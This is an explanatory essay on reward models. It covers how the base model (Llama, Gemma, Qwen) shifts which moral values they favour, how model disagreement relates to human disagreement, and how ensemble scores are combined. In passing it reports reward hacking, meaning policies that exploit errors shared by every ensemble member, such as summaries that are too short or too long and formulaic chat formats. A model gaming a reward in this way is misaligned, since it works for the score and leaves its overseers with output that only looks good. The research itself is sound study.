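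When scoring answers for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 or 62 per cent of the time. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.7 against 2.3 on average, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

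A second dictionary covers five moral foundations. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question was negative. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions. Ranking "obedience" high under both doesn't show that a model values obedience, so these three results are weaker evidence of a moral difference.

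The researchers then looked for the source. In the base models themselves, before any reward training, Llama also gave agency words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma communion words. To find the largest differences across the whole vocabulary, they scored each token by

½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is its probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The logarithms alone would be dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other has a log difference of 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it, and the weight ½ (p + q) shrinks that to almost nothing. By this measure "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

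For the controlled runs, the team trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two close together. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did, and still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two publicly available reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve part of the base model.

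These runs are strong evidence that the base model causes some of the differences in scores, at least for models with two to three billion parameters. The preference data also affects the scores, since more of it narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma.

### From single words to full answers

A preference for one kind of word is not enough to infer that a Llama-based reward model would favour "tell her", which lets the sister decide for herself, or that a Gemma-based one would favour protecting the marriage. Honesty between siblings is also a matter of relationships, and "she has a right to decide" is only one of many arguments for telling her. A full answer's length, tone or degree of confidence could also outweigh the word preference.

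Some evidence suggests that base models affect the scores of longer texts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked full answers written by their own base model, or by a close relative, higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and the reward models' training data did not explain it. But it could easily reflect familiar phrasing, and the answers were not about moral dilemmas. The search for longer answers in the 2025 study produced patterns like those for single words, but the team presents the search as a proof of concept.

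A direct test would measure each reward model's margin between one-word verdicts, such as "honesty" and "kindness", and its average margin between full answers that argue for them. If single words predict full answers, the two measures should rank the models in a similar order. Ten models would be barely enough, because the rank correlation tau would have to reach about 0.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and models that share a developer or a base model provide less evidence than independent ones. Until someone runs such a test, the one-word results are a reason to compare several base models, but they don't predict which answer any of them would favour in the sister's case.

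### Two reasons for a spread of scores

Scores for the same answer can vary because the models lack data or because people disagree. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The second is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which more votes of the same kind would measure more precisely but not reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread across several trained models and aleatoric uncertainty from the spread across annotators.

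*AERO* (2026) uses a standard way to separate the two from predictions alone:

disagreement between models = total uncertainty − average uncertainty within each model

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two options and 0 when the outcome is certain. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. In the invented cases below, four reward models each predict the share of people who prefer "tell her" to "do not tell her".

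| Predictions | Total | Average within each model | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 98%, 98%, 2%, 2% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

In the first row, the models all predict that people are divided. In the second, each model strongly favours one answer, but they favour different ones, so at least two have learned something wrong. The third row looks like a settled question, but the same pattern can arise when people are deeply divided. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that ordinary Bradley-Terry training collapses a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference into the same label. Four models trained on those labels can all learn the same large margin, and adding more labelled pairs would make them agree more closely. This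 fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that margins on pairs that divided annotators resembled those on pairs they agreed on.

Perfectly trained reward models would agree on the winner even when people are divided. If 60 per cent of people favour telling the sister, two people picked at random agree 52 per cent of the time, but every accurate model gives "tell her" the higher score. Agreement between models on which answer scores higher therefore cannot show whether a pair is contested. The gap between the two scores could show this if it matched the split in votes.

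A 60/40 split in votes could also come from people with firm, opposite views or from people who are all torn and might answer differently next week. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to tell these cases apart by asking some annotators the same question twice. If everyone has a firm view, two different people disagree 48 per cent of the time and nobody changes their own answer. If everyone is torn, two different people still disagree 48 per cent of the time, but each person also changes their own answer 48 per cent of the time. The difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement between people, and it can't be calculated from preference datasets that record only one vote per annotator on each question.

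### Does disagreement between models follow disagreement between people?

The most encouraging evidence comes from language models that label text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how 13 of these models and people classified the same texts. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, the models' average agreement with a held-out person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people. But these were general language models following written instructions, and they had not been trained on the same majority labels. Training on shared labels can make reward models agree about a contested pair.

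A test with reward models was less encouraging. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed a growing share of the labels in their training data and checked whether five separately trained Bradley-Terry models disagreed more. An ideal measure of label conflict would rise until half the labels were reversed and then fall, because a dataset with every label reversed is consistent again. The team's own distributional model followed this pattern, but disagreement among the five Bradley-Terry models did not.

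That failure is less serious than it sounds, because all five models were trained on the same conflicting labels and would be expected to learn the same, smaller margins. An ensemble's spread is supposed to show where data is lacking, but it was about the same on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. Randomly reversed labels are also a crude substitute for moral disagreement, which arises over particular dilemmas because of people's values.

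Developers can instead build human disagreement into an ensemble. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models together so that the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. If the models are weighted equally, the closest they can come to a 60/40 split is five against three. A single model can do something similar if it predicts a distribution of scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the predicted scores formed separate peaks more often as human disagreement grew.

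No study has tested whether ordinary reward models disagree more on dilemmas that divide people. Researchers could start with the method in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), which searches a large pool for the response pairs on which two reward models differ most, because random samples often miss them. A judge then picks the better answer in each pair. For moral dilemmas, it would be better to collect 20 or more votes on each pair, along with votes on pairs where the models agree. Researchers would need that comparison to tell whether the models' disagreement was informative.

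### What an ensemble does when its members split

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily the members of an ensemble come to differ. The team pretrained five language models that were identical except for their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, and then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Yet when two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Some of those answers were probably close in quality, so this rate overstates the conflict. Still, before attributing a disagreement between two reward models to one being built on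 Llama and the other on Gemma, a researcher should know how much two Gemma models with different seeds disagree.

An ensemble then needs a rule for combining its members' scores. If the rule takes the lowest score for each answer, adding a constant to one model's scores can change the winner, even though it changes none of that model's preferences. Suppose one model scores "tell her" at 2 and "do not tell her" at 1, while a second scores them at 12 and 13. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so "tell her" wins. Subtracting 20 from both of the second model's scores makes the lowest scores −8 and −7, so "do not tell her" wins. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Averaging also avoids the problem, but it lets the model with the widest range of scores dominate.

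Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are versions of one formula:

combined score = −β ln(average of exp(−score / β))

Here β is the weight on the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. When β is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, the result is close to the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the usual way to penalise disagreement. If eight members score "tell her" at 2 and two score it at −3, the average is 1.

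| β | Full formula | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.22 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −21.2 |

At β = 0.1, the top of the range developers commonly use, the full formula lets the two dissenting models almost block an answer on their own. The variance version produces a score far below the lowest score any member gave, which no interpretation of the ensemble could justify.

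Suppose that all ten members score the balanced survey at 0.5. Averaging favours "tell her", by 1 to 0.5, but the full formula with β = 1 favours the survey. The formula looks like a technical precaution, yet it determines whether the sibling gets a verdict. This caution is sensible if the two dissenters are mistaken about an unusual answer. But if they reflect a minority who would find the verdict wrong, the rule teaches the policy to avoid controversial advice, and developers should defend that choice on its merits. Hahami and colleagues similarly argue that penalising variance helps only when the variance tracks the model's lack of knowledge. Eisenstein's team found that the lowest-score rule performed worse than the average, the median and the average minus the standard deviation.

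Developers can also consult an outside judge when reward models disagree. *AERO* does this, but filters out comparisons that would remain ambiguous under any one model. This saves effort, because the models learn little from another vote on an evenly divided question. However, the sister's dilemma would then go to a person only if the models failed to identify it as contested. That person's answer would enter the data as a single label, so it would be safer to ask several people and record how they split.

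### Why shared errors survive

Combining reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. Suppose every model subtracts 1.5 points for expressed doubt and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45 but leaves the 1.5-point penalty unchanged. None of the usual rules for combining scores would detect the penalty, because the models agree on it. A shared penalty of this kind is realistic, since all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score hedged answers lower.

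Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models beat single models, and that ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited errors that every member shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat policies overused formulaic answer formats.

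The ensembles that need the least compute are the least likely to expose a moral bias. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, describes a common design in which several small networks score the same internal state of one language model. If that language model favours words of agency, every network starts from the same bias, so a narrow spread in their scores is not evidence that the bias is absent. *RewardUQ* also found that the model's size and starting point affected the results more than anything else it varied.

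An ensemble that mixes base models would partly offset the differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. It would do little about the secular and left-leaning tendencies that several reward models share. Where one member ranks freedom first and another ranks love first, their average is a compromise that may match neither the annotators' values nor those of the people who ask for advice.
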